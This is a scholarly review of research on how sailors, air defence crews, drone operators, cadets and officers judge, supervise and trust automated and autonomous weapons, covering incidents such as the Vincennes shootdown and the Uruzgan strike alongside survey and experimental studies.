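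Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other gun that books fell off the desks. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings, which its pilot probably never heard.

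Before it sailed, the Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness ratings. Its crew had practised against missiles, small boats and attacking aircraft, and in one exercise near the Philippines they had to distinguish attackers from ordinary air traffic. But the ship deployed at short notice, missed two exercises designed for the Gulf, and had never been in combat. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday and of F-14s newly based at Bandar Abbas. The crew had also learned to rely on one another's reports. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended this habit, arguing that nobody can check every piece of data in a battle.

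Navy medical experts suggested that the crewman who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". *Machine Failing* cites later studies that put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Aegis's large screens could not show altitude, and the smaller consoles showed it as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had pushed unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display that would indicate this.

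A later reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, suggests another way the crew could have been misled. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who called up the old number would have seen correct data showing a descent, but for the wrong aircraft.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner. Two of the frigate's crew recalled thinking it was a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat. The Sides crew served in the same navy and had heard the Vincennes report an F-14, but they were not fighting gunboats. The pressure of that fight therefore probably explains the Vincennes crew's mistake better than anything the Navy taught all its crews.

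The Patriot crews relied on a computer that was wrong, so the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. The officers of the Vincennes, by contrast, neglected correct information from Aegis and relied on colleagues who were mistaken. The Department of Defense report concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from Aegis. His crew do not fit the definition of algorithm aversion, however, because nobody decided that Aegis was wrong.

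One cruiser is not enough evidence of how the Navy teaches its crews to treat automation, but Hawley presents some naval units as a model for the Army. He writes that the crews of nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks maintain an "intelligent wariness" that lets them catch small errors early, and that Patriot units have not matched them.

### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence has gradually changed what armed forces regard as adequate human control. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. As designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Their role became "minimal but impossibly complex", because they have little to do for hours but must then understand within seconds what the system is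 doing and whether it is right. Bode and Watts think that armed forces came to see this role as normal without anyone openly deciding that it was enough, and that this acceptance now undermines efforts to set a stricter legal standard.

Hawley's experience supports part of this argument. American rules have long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but he says nobody clearly defined the term and officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

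The history of Patriot also contains evidence against a steady decline in the standard of human control. The Air Force took back the authority to fire after two accidents, and an official panel called for more human control, so armed forces did not simply get used to having less. The Vincennes fits the claim of decline poorly for a different reason: its captain kept the decision to fire and turned the key himself. His control failed because of haste and bad information, not because he had delegated the choice of target. To show that the standard has fallen, researchers would need to compare what officers considered adequate control before and after these weapons arrived.

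The usual reply to Bode and Watts is that air defence weapons work within tight limits. Phalanx protects one ship, for a few seconds at a time, against objects flying at it. An article in War on the Rocks goes further and argues that some weapons, such as ship self-defence systems, work less well with a human in the loop. A sailor who had to approve each shot at a missile seconds away might only add delay. Bode and Watts accept that crews use these weapons in controlled settings but deny that this makes the control meaningful. They argue that operators also need to understand how the weapon picks its targets, know what is happening around it and be able to question its choices.

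The reply is convincing for Phalanx on the open sea, but less so for Patriot over Iraq, because a limit on targets is only as reliable as the machine's ability to tell them apart. Patriot's orders in 2003 allowed it to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but gave it no general role against aircraft. It still shot down two aircraft, because the computer had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and had generated a false ballistic missile track near the other.

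Geographic limits on a weapon's use can also fail when the weapon moves. The Vincennes investigation noted that the Navy had designed its aircraft identification tools mainly for the open ocean. In the Persian Gulf, air routes covered at least half of the navigable water, and more than 1,700 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week.

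## What have researchers observed inside drone crews?

Drone crews often have much longer to decide than the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, which had about a minute. Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019), in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, quote a Predator operator who watched one house for a month, at least eleven hours a day. Crews spend much of that time working out who the people on the screen are and whether they are dangerous. An autonomous weapon would take over that judgement, so it helps to know how crews make it and how it affects them.

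### How researchers got in

Security rules forbid crews from discussing the details of their work with anyone who lacks either a clearance or a need to know. Jevglevskaja and Galliott found only a handful of airmen who had told their stories publicly, and they warn against treating those few as typical. Other researchers gained closer access in different ways, which affected what each could learn.

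The researcher with the best access to drone crews was Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot who studied them for his MIT doctoral thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft* (2011). According to Geographical Imaginations' *Predatory networks*, a blog post about the thesis, he interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 intelligence coordinators and 8 image analysts in 2009 and 2010. He also watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The published thesis has long passages blacked out. Cullen wanted to show that drone crews take an active part in war, so he had a reason to stress their skill.

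In *24/7*, the anthropologist Elish (2018) reports on fourteen months she spent between 2010 and 2015 among Air Force officers, contractors and engineers at six places in the United States. She found her first contacts through a drone industry conference. She negotiated for several months with the office of the Air Force's chief scientist for interviews with pilots, but the talks failed, and she never saw a mission or a training session. Most of the people she met were officers. One commander joked that he would end the interview if she used the "d-word", meaning drone. Her fieldwork is better evidence of how officers explain the work than of what crews do on a shift.

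The most private material comes from *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, for which the management scholars Rauch and Ansari read 43 diaries that Air Force drone personnel had kept for themselves, some for six months and one for twelve years. They made their first contacts during off-duty time at a military base in South Asia, and diarists then recommended colleagues. They interviewed all 43 people off base, and one researcher visited a US drone base several times. A diary is less guarded than an interview approved by a commander, but people who keep diaries and lend them to strangers may be more troubled or more reflective than their colleagues.

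### Building a picture

A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator sit side by side, with an intelligence coordinator in the same room. Many more people work elsewhere. Rauch and Ansari cite an estimate that keeping one drone on watch around the clock takes four aircraft and 210 people. About 60 of those people work near the war zone. The others include 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators, 56 intelligence analysts and several lawyers.

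The crews Cullen observed described their task as "building a picture", and the video was only part of it. Even on scripted training missions, they looked at objects on the screen and asked, "What is that?" To find out, they had to talk to ground commanders and analysts in other places, who might disagree. Elish uses these observations to argue that "unmanned" is a misleading word. The aircraft supplies images, but people interpret them to claim that a man is digging a ditch or burying a bomb. Air Force plans for autonomy tend to leave this work out. If she is right, software that labels a vehicle replaces only one contributor to a long discussion, and people still have to do the rest or decide to go without it.

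Dividing judgement among several people can also make an error worse. In *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, the sociologist Holder examines an attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. He used two military inquiries and a transcript of the drone crew's conversation, which the US military released after freedom of information requests. He did no fieldwork.

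American special forces had landed near a village before dawn to look for an explosives factory. A Predator crew spent almost four hours following three vehicles that seemed to threaten the troops. The crew expected an enemy force, and they called the vehicles a "convoy" and their movement away from the village "flanking". When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot said, "This is definitely it, this is their force." Image analysts in Florida reported children. The crew disputed this, and after a long discussion with the controller who coordinated air support from the ground, the description changed to "adolescents", which restricted an attack much less.

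Two helicopters then destroyed all three vehicles on the ground commander's authority. The passengers were civilians from the Hazara minority, travelling together at night because they feared the Taliban. The military inquiries concluded that as many as 16 died, while Rauch and Ansari report 23 deaths.

The first inquiry accused the drone crew of a bias towards attack. The second, which examined only the crew's conduct, found that the first had exaggerated their part. Holder points out that the helicopters' attack seems to have surprised the crew. They had influenced what the commander believed but had little part in his decision. He thinks writers on drones have relied too heavily on the transcript because it is vivid and seems to explain everything. The transcript draws attention to what a few people said in a control station and away from failures elsewhere, such as the poorly run command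 posts that the first inquiry also blamed.

The crew's mistake resembles the one on the Vincennes, where a crewman reported the dive he expected to see. But nobody was shooting at the drone crew, and they had hours to change their minds. The extra time did not help because they spent it looking for weapons. Holder describes Uruzgan as the only US drone operation whose details are public, largely because it took place on a conventional battlefield and was not a targeted killing.

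### Crews redesign their own job

Drone crews did not always take part in this discussion, and Cullen calls the early Predator crew "a passive source of data". During the Bosnian operations of the mid-1990s, the Predator's control station was not allowed to handle classified information. The crew flew through a list of 50 to 300 targets while planners sat in a tent outside and talked to them by telephone or through the tent flaps.

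Drone crews and their commanders made their own changes to how they worked. They added voice and text links to the troops below, which the designers had not provided. Commanders travelled to Afghanistan and Iraq to get to know the units they supported. Airmen who had returned from working with the CIA persuaded the Air Force to run missions from Nevada, where they could access secure intelligence, and one coordinator inside the control station replaced the planners in the tent. General Atomics had not given the early crews manuals, so experienced operators taught newcomers how to manage an unpredictable machine.

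Cullen found that the crews wanted more important work as well as better information. They moved from collecting images, which had low status, to assessing threats and helping commanders decide. Once their aircraft carried missiles, they could claim to be fighters. One Reaper squadron changed its vocabulary so that sensor operators flew a "targeting pod", as they would in a fighter, instead of operating a "sensor ball". The squadron hoped the new words would make its crews more assertive.

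In this case, the crews welcomed technology that gave them more decisions to make, which served both their wish for status and the needs of the mission. Cullen lists trust in automation, experience, skill and social contact among the influences on how they worked, so a machine's error rate is unlikely to be the only thing that matters to them. The same crews might accept software that flies the aircraft but resist software that reduces them to supplying data again. That would be consistent with Byrnes's survey, in which pilots wanted computers to take over routine circling.

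Procedures that crews invent can be dangerous as well as useful. Elish cites Snook's study of a 1994 accident in which two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook blamed "practical drift", in which people slowly replace written procedure with habits that work well locally. The danger comes when two groups with different habits meet. A rule that somebody must check a machine's targets could erode the same way, without anyone deciding to drop it.

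Officers also defended the status of drone work by redefining what counts as honourable. Colonel Eric Mathewson, a fighter pilot who commanded the drone wing at Creech, told a reporter that "valor is doing what is right", whether or not it involves danger. Others found the work harder to admire. Elish describes a Colonel Weston, a composite of individuals she wanted to protect, at an Air National Guard base that had replaced its fighter jets with Reapers. His unit called its missions "making the donuts", after an American advertisement in which a weary baker gets up to do the same job every day. Shifts ran day and night, the pilots seldom saw one another, and morale was very low.

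Elish concludes that drone warfare is coming to resemble civilian shift work. That could weaken one source of resistance to autonomy, since people rarely object to losing the dullest part of a job. But it could also weaken the habits that units develop by spending time together and that help them catch mistakes.

### Killing people they have watched

Drone crews mostly reject the idea, often put forward by critics, that killing from thousands of miles away feels like playing a video game. Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown both the Predator and the Reaper, interviewed 111 crew members from 13 squadrons. According to Jevglevskaja and Galliott, none of them thought the work was comparable to a game. Because Campo came from their own community, they may have known which answer was respectable. The operator who watched the house for a month accepted the comparison, but said it was like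 playing the same level every day for four years.

British crews describe similar reactions. Peter Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes a sensor operator who watched a prisoner being beheaded, unable to stop it, eighteen hours after returning from helping on a children's activity trip. Another airman, who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper, was surprised that his body reacted the same way to both, with a dry mouth and a sick feeling. In his article *The Distance Paradox*, Lee argues that crews are a continent away from their targets but about as close to them, visually and emotionally, as airmen were in the First World War.

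The diaries suggest that long surveillance creates a one-sided acquaintance. One crew nicknamed a flashy local woman "Kim Kardashian" and flew their drone over on quiet night shifts to follow her love life. Another diarist had watched a family celebrate a son's wedding and later hold funerals for several cousins killed in an American strike. Fighter pilots rarely see their targets for so long or stay to watch what happens after the explosion, but drone crews usually stay because they have to report who is dead.

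Rauch and Ansari call the result emotional ambivalence, meaning that the same person has conflicting feelings about whether the work is right or wrong. One pilot wrote of "great joy" at perhaps doing good when he fired, and of lasting horror and sadness if the crew had got it wrong. Many were proud of protecting troops and glad to have "no more funerals to go to". Yet that safety also troubled them, because the people they killed had no chance to fight back. Olsthoorn's view that soldiers see nothing new in killing without risk may describe what the profession says better than what some of its members feel.

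One diarist was ashamed that, as they understood the rules, any male over twelve counted as a combatant. Another could not accept that the United States had paid a family $5,000 for a death and the same amount for a destroyed car. Because these complaints are about who becomes a target and what the military owes afterwards, neither more accurate missiles nor a machine that applied the same rules more consistently would resolve them.

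Elish heard little of this from the officers she met, who treated stories of traumatised drone pilots as a misunderstanding by the press. She notes that people who admit to trauma face stigma and can lose their duties. Rauch and Ansari's diarists also hid their feelings at work, so both accounts could be accurate. Interviews that an armed force arranges with its own crews may therefore miss much of the strain.

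### Who stayed and who left

Rauch and Ansari sorted the 43 people by how they coped. Twenty-one fell back on duty and the chain of command, and four of them later left the Air Force. Fifteen looked for a new purpose, such as protecting Afghan schoolgirls. One of these no longer believed in the war, but touched a bobblehead of a dead comrade after every shift to remember why she went on. Four of the fifteen left. The remaining seven treated the work as a job that paid well, and six of them left. (These numbers come from the study's list of individuals. Its main text gives slightly different ones for the first two groups.)

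All seven in the last group were new to the military, while everyone else had served before. The one newcomer who stayed was a technician who repaired the aircraft and took no part in the missions. Rauch and Ansari suggest that experienced people had stronger ties to the service and found it harder to leave. Seven newcomers are too few to tell whether they left because their way of coping failed or because they had less to give up. Military identity made many pilots unwilling to fly drones such as the Predator, but it may have helped people already in the job to keep doing it.

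The diarists got little help from their superiors. Their requests for it were "quickly muted", and some were told to "man up". Emotional trouble was taboo, so most people dealt with it alone or in a notebook.

The Air Force has paid some attention to the problem. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, a paper on how chaplains can support drone crews, describes Human Performance Teams, which are meant to reduce psychological stress among operators. In *Flipping the Script*, Schmitt, an Air Force major, writes that the service has recognised for almost a decade that drone crews need "dwell", the period out of combat that other troops get between deployments. Such measures may have reached some bases too late for the diarists. They are better suited to relieving exhaustion than to helping someone who believes a strike was wrong, and a support team does little for someone who thinks asking for help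 will end their career.

### Robots that soldiers welcomed

Bomb-disposal teams took to their machines far more readily. For her 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel from every branch of the military. They used small, remotely controlled robots to inspect and disarm explosives. Many named their robots, and some painted the name on the side. They insisted that a robot was only a tool, but when one blew up, some felt a sense of loss as well as anger at losing good equipment. Carpenter wondered whether such attachment might make a soldier hesitate to send a robot into danger, but her interviewees said it did not affect their work.

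Bomb-disposal robots met so little resistance because they took over the walk towards the bomb, left the technician's expertise as necessary as before, and killed nobody. Drones also offered their crews safety, but they threatened pilots' standing and brought crews a new kind of closeness to the people they killed. Soldiers' affection for a bomb-disposal robot is therefore evidence against the idea that they dislike robots as such, but it is little evidence of whether they would let a weapon choose its own targets.

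### From steering to supervising

Jevglevskaja and Galliott study drone crews partly because they expect people to work with increasingly autonomous weapons. They call drones the only example of such advanced systems whose users have described how they adapted, but Hawley recorded the experience of Patriot crews, who supervised a weapon that could fire by itself. Drone crews, by contrast, mostly watched a few people for a long time and fired when a person told them to. Nearly all the drone crews in these studies were American, with a few British ones, and most fought enemies who could not shoot down their aircraft.

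Supervising an autonomous drone instead of steering one could ease the moral strain or worsen it. A supervisor who never follows a family for weeks has less to grieve over. But the diarists suffered most when a strike went wrong, and a supervisor would still see the bodies without having chosen the target. That might feel more like the beheading that Lee's sensor operator watched but could not stop. Elish's argument about hidden labour suggests that judgement would move to the people who train the software and set its limits, who are even further from the results.

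People's sense of responsibility may matter more than distance. Rauch and Ansari write that nobody in their study denied responsibility to feel better, but some of their quotations suggest otherwise. One pilot said that choosing targets was other people's job and that he was "just the one who exercises what has been decided". He had already left the moral decision to his superiors, so he might not much mind if a machine made part of it. Crew members who had questioned every target would probably mind a great deal, but a number of them had already left.

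## What do soldiers say and do when asked to trust a machine with force?

The drone crews that Cullen, Elish and others studied never had to decide whether to let a machine choose a target, because people chose every target. Other researchers have asked soldiers about this in surveys and interviews, and a few have tested whether soldiers follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Most of the people they questioned were cadets or officers, and most were imagining weapons they had never used.

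### A pilot in the cockpit

Troops who call in air strikes have good reason to care who flies the aircraft, since a misplaced bomb can kill them. Macdonald and Schneider ran a survey experiment with American troops who do this job, which they discussed in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018). In scenarios with a high risk to both the aircrew and the troops on the ground, 63 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft to a remotely piloted one.

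Critics writing in War on the Rocks doubted that the respondents had ever been in such a situation, since they had been fighting insurgents. The critics argued that troops who regularly work with drones judge them as they would any other aircraft. Another War on the Rocks article cited the battle for Raqqa, Syria, where ground forces kept asking for Predators and Reapers although other aircraft were available. Its evidence was an Air Force news release. Heavy demand shows that troops found drones useful, but not which aircraft they would pick if they could have only one. Still, experience in Raqqa may well have changed some minds after the survey.

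Scharre offered a technical explanation in a reply published by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank. A drone's camera gives its pilot a sharp but narrow picture, known as a "soda straw" view, while a pilot in a cockpit can see the surroundings. He thought better drones could solve many of the troops' concerns. If he is right, culture had little to do with the preference for crewed aircraft, which should fade as cameras improve. Both kinds of aircraft in the survey also had human pilots, so it is weak evidence of how troops would view aircraft that choose their own targets.

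### Where Australian cadets drew the line

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24, for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). They described robots with four levels of independence and asked how willing the trainees would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission".

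Only 3.3 per cent of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot if a human operator controlled every function, and 6 per cent if it performed some programmed functions by itself under human control. Opinion changed sharply once the robot could use force. When it could make pre-programmed decisions about force within a set area, 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with it, and about a sixth were unsure. Only 13.2 per cent were fully willing to deploy with a robot that could decide to use force even more independently.

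Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling to deploy with this last kind of robot, but in their own figures just under half of the whole group were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. The shares were 41.9 per cent of the Navy trainees, 48.2 per cent of the Army trainees and 50 per cent of the Air Force trainees. Reaching a majority requires counting the people who were unsure.

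More surprisingly, about half of the trainees would have gone to war beside the third robot. Galliott and Wyatt call it semi-autonomous, but it resembles Corporal Varga's drones in their self-directed mode, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

The trainees also rated the risks and benefits that influenced their answers. More than 86 per cent called accurate targeting important, and 83 per cent said the same of safety, compared with 75.5 per cent for loss of human control and 59.4 per cent for accountability. Between 83 and 89 per cent thought it important that robots could reduce harm to Australian troops, allies and civilians, but fewer than 12 per cent said the same of reducing harm to enemy soldiers.

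Trainees dismissed a conflict with their service's values as unimportant more often than any other risk on the list. This is weak support for the idea that professional identity makes soldiers resist autonomy, but these trainees had barely begun to form a professional identity. Galliott and Wyatt make a similar point about the differences between the services. Army trainees were the most opposed to the third robot and Navy trainees the least, although they had all trained mostly together. The difference probably came more from the kind of person who chooses each service, or from the jobs the trainees expected to do, than from years spent in it.

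### What serving soldiers asked for

The US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, wanted to know what soldiers would require of an autonomous weapon. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 130 soldiers, mostly Americans, between December 2023 and September 2024, some online and others just after exercises against a mock enemy.

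Eighty-eight people who answered open questions about lethal autonomous weapons disagreed widely. Some would never use one. Others would accept one if a person gave permission or pulled the trigger, and a few were content to let the machine identify, choose and attack targets. Soldiers were generally more comfortable letting a machine find targets than letting it shoot. They expected such weapons to make a unit deadlier and safer, but did not see them as potential "battle buddies".

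Many of the soldiers' worries would apply to any new equipment: flat batteries, bad weather, lost connections and breakdowns. They also wanted an emergency stop and an explanation of how the machine had told friend from foe. Some said they would have to stay close to the weapon and watch it more carefully, which would cancel part of its advantage.

In their written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly troops and civilians. A smaller group of 22 said how confident the AI would have to be about a person, a vehicle or a four-legged robot before they acted at each stage of an attack. Their average was between 70 and 80 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy is measured over many targets while confidence applies to one, and some of the stages came well before any shot. Even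 so, people who demand near perfection in principle may accept less when they face a particular decision.

Finnish staff officers were more willing to give machines demanding work. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025, all with ten to fifteen years of service. Some of the statements the officers judged were about military AI in general, not just cyberwarfare, including one that advanced AI could run precisely limited operations on its own and even give orders to soldiers.

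The officers strongly supported using AI for difficult military tasks as long as a person stayed involved. Many wrote that a human must answer for lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous systems, but not to people. By autumn 2025 most rejected restricting AI to routine data collection and monitoring, because they thought such limits would give the enemy an advantage. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority". The officers' reasoning resembles Finland's for leaving the mine ban treaty.

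Turunen and Keinonen made agreement easier by telling the officers to assume that there were no legal obstacles and that other NATO members had approved a similar system. Their paper is also imprecise about what human involvement means. It summarises the officers' demand as a human on the loop, but in many of their comments the officers asked for a human in the loop.

Janar Pekarev, a sociologist who worked at the Estonian Military Academy, interviewed 18 military personnel about robotic ground vehicles and a possible shift to autonomous weapons. He reported the results in *Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)* (Pekarev, 2023). The interviews took place in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as he points out in *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024). By 2024, he writes, people had come to see AI-powered drones as an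 integral part of conventional war. His interviews are therefore a useful record of opinion before that change, but they are an unreliable guide to what people have thought since.

### How a conjoint experiment works

If a survey asks officers whether they care about civilian deaths, nearly all will say yes. A conjoint experiment avoids asking directly. Researchers describe an imaginary product or weapon with several features, each set at random by a computer, and ask people to rate it as a whole. They then use many ratings to work out which features affected the scores.

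Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this method in October 2023 with officers at the US Army War College and the Naval War College, which train future generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he wrote that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied: where the system operates, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, how many civilians it kills, how many soldiers it saves, how much it helps the mission, who regulates it and which other country has it. One combination might be a very precise, fully autonomous ground system for strikes that kills few civilians and that China also uses. Each officer saw nine combinations and rated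 their trust in each from 1 to 5.

Because the computer assigns the other features at random, the fully autonomous systems are on average no more precise, deadly or useful than the rest. Any difference in their average rating must come from the autonomy or from chance. After Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 and systems that shared control with a person averaged 0.68. The difference of −0.09, about a third of a point on the original scale, is called the average marginal component effect.

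| Change in one feature | Effect on trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From the fewest to the most civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |

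Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but this doesn't show that they matter three times as much to officers as human control, because the size of an effect depends on how far the researcher varies the feature. Lushenko varied civilian deaths far more drastically than precision or autonomy. The lowest figure was zero to two deaths, and one officer objected to a system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers.

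The effect of autonomy on trust also depended on the system's purpose. Officers trusted full autonomy least when the system carried out strikes. One would trust a strike system "without a human to hold accountable" only if it were more than 95 per cent accurate. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust.

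American regulation did almost as well as the international regulation Lushenko stresses, averaging 0.66 against 0.67. Officers seem to have wanted some outside rules without caring much who made them. It made no clear difference whether the system worked on land, in the air or in space, or whether China, Russia or an ally also had it.

On Lushenko's trust scale, where 0.5 means neither trust nor distrust, officers' average scores were above 0.5 even for fully autonomous systems, partly because many of those systems were not for killing. Average trust fell below the midpoint, to 0.47, when civilian deaths were highest. Lushenko interprets the results as showing that officers are sceptical of AI, though the averages seem less negative than that.

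Although the article's title refers to the "war room", where leaders decide on strategy, the officers in Lushenko's experiment read about a technology that the Army used in battle. The experiment is therefore better evidence about weapons than about advice to presidents. Lushenko argues that officers apply much the same standards at every level. He may be right, and he cites research in which senior British officers weighed largely similar considerations.

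In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 American university students who were training to become officers. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, especially when these helped the mission most. The difference could be due to age or to experience, since many of the senior officers had been to war and the students had not. If age explains it, the next generation of officers will delegate more readily, but if experience does, they may grow more careful once they have seen targeting go wrong.

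### Approving without trusting

Officers can approve of a system they do not trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reached this conclusion from another experiment, also carried out at the two war colleges in October 2023. This time he varied two features instead of nine: whether the AI made battlefield or strategic decisions, and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. Each officer read one of the four resulting scenarios, or a fifth version that specified neither feature, and rated both trust and support from 1 to 5.

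Officers liked strategic decisions under machine oversight least. Trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the fifth group, and support was 18.3 per cent lower. Lushenko calls battlefield decisions under machine oversight "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine directs the people. Support for it was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the fifth group, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

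Civilians show a similar gap. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) call it the "trust paradox" and found it most clearly in police surveillance, which Americans supported much more than they trusted. Several beliefs helped explain the gap: that the benefits outweighed the risks, that AI saves effort, that later versions would be more reliable, and that missing out would be a disadvantage.

Lushenko suspects that officers feel obliged to embrace a kind of war they do not want because their leaders insist that speed will decide it. Marines similarly told Schneider and Macdonald that uncrewed aircraft were inevitable. Fear of falling behind is a less convincing explanation for the gap between support and trust, since the officers who felt it most also tended to trust AI more. Supporting a weapon without trusting it may also be consistent, because a person can sensibly support its development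 to find out whether it deserves trust.

The gap matters because senior officers can get a weapon into the budget, but units still have to trust it enough to use it. Galliott and Wyatt expect that a platoon whose commander is unwilling to serve beside an armed robot will ignore it or leave it behind.

### Testing West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured what people did with a machine's advice. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the experiment for a very small amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with 702 people from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The 702 were the participants who had attended university and were no older than 25.

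Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

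Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and as algorithm aversion when a participant failed to follow the AI's correct advice. They measured both using only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The estimated risk of making an error by following the AI was then 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

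The rates of algorithm aversion were almost equal, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues infer that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, but their totals cast doubt on this. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI adviser, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. They count 516, so they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as averse to algorithms.

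The finding on automation bias holds despite this problem and may understate the difference between cadets and the public. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone who started out right. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets therefore probably started with more correct answers, yet wrong advice led them to change fewer of them.

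It is harder to say why. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed this effect. The cadets also took part three years after the public, and AI tools became common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising a wing does not depend on knowing about technology, but they accept that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI partly reflects the later date. West Point's teaching on AI and decisions in war may also have helped. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare the cadets with civilian students tested in the same year, or test cadets before and after the training.

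Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds after advice from a well-tested adviser, but in only 4.6 per cent when the adviser was still in testing. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). There is no sign here that army culture had taught these cadets to dislike machines, which should have made them resist the AI more than the analyst. However, the task was only to recognise an aircraft, and nobody fired.

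### Soldiers and civilians

The West Point cadets were both keener on AI and warier of it than the public, although writers on autonomous weapons have often assumed that soldiers would be keener on these weapons than civilians are. The share of cadets who agreed that AI is exciting exceeded the share who disagreed by about 80 points, compared with 62 points among the public. The public also agreed, by a net 27 points, that AI is more accurate than people, while cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing. Cadets worried more about AI's dangers but were much less likely to call it sinister.

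Civilians who oppose autonomous weapons tend to object on principle. In a 2019 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Galliott and Wyatt describe, 59 per cent of Australians opposed these weapons and 16 per cent supported them. The most common reason among opponents across all the countries polled was that machines should not be allowed to kill. The Australian trainees, also surveyed in 2019, put accuracy and safety first. Some of this contrast comes from the survey design, since the poll asked only opponents for their reasons while every trainee rated a list of risks. But the contrast fits what American soldiers told the Armaments Center and the views of Ramos, who objected to autonomous weapons mainly where he expected them to fail.

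Officers may also differ from the public in how they respond to regulation. Lushenko notes that Kreps and colleagues found it did not affect public support for AI, whereas it clearly raised trust among the officers he studied. Officers work under rules and can lose their careers for breaking them, so they have more to gain from knowing where the limits are. Lushenko suggests that political approval may also help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

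In other respects, the military and the public have similar views. Both prefer a person to keep some control, and both lose confidence in a weapon that hits the wrong targets. Pekarev held six focus groups with 53 members of the public, compared them with his military interviews, and described the shared outlook as "unity in uncertainty".

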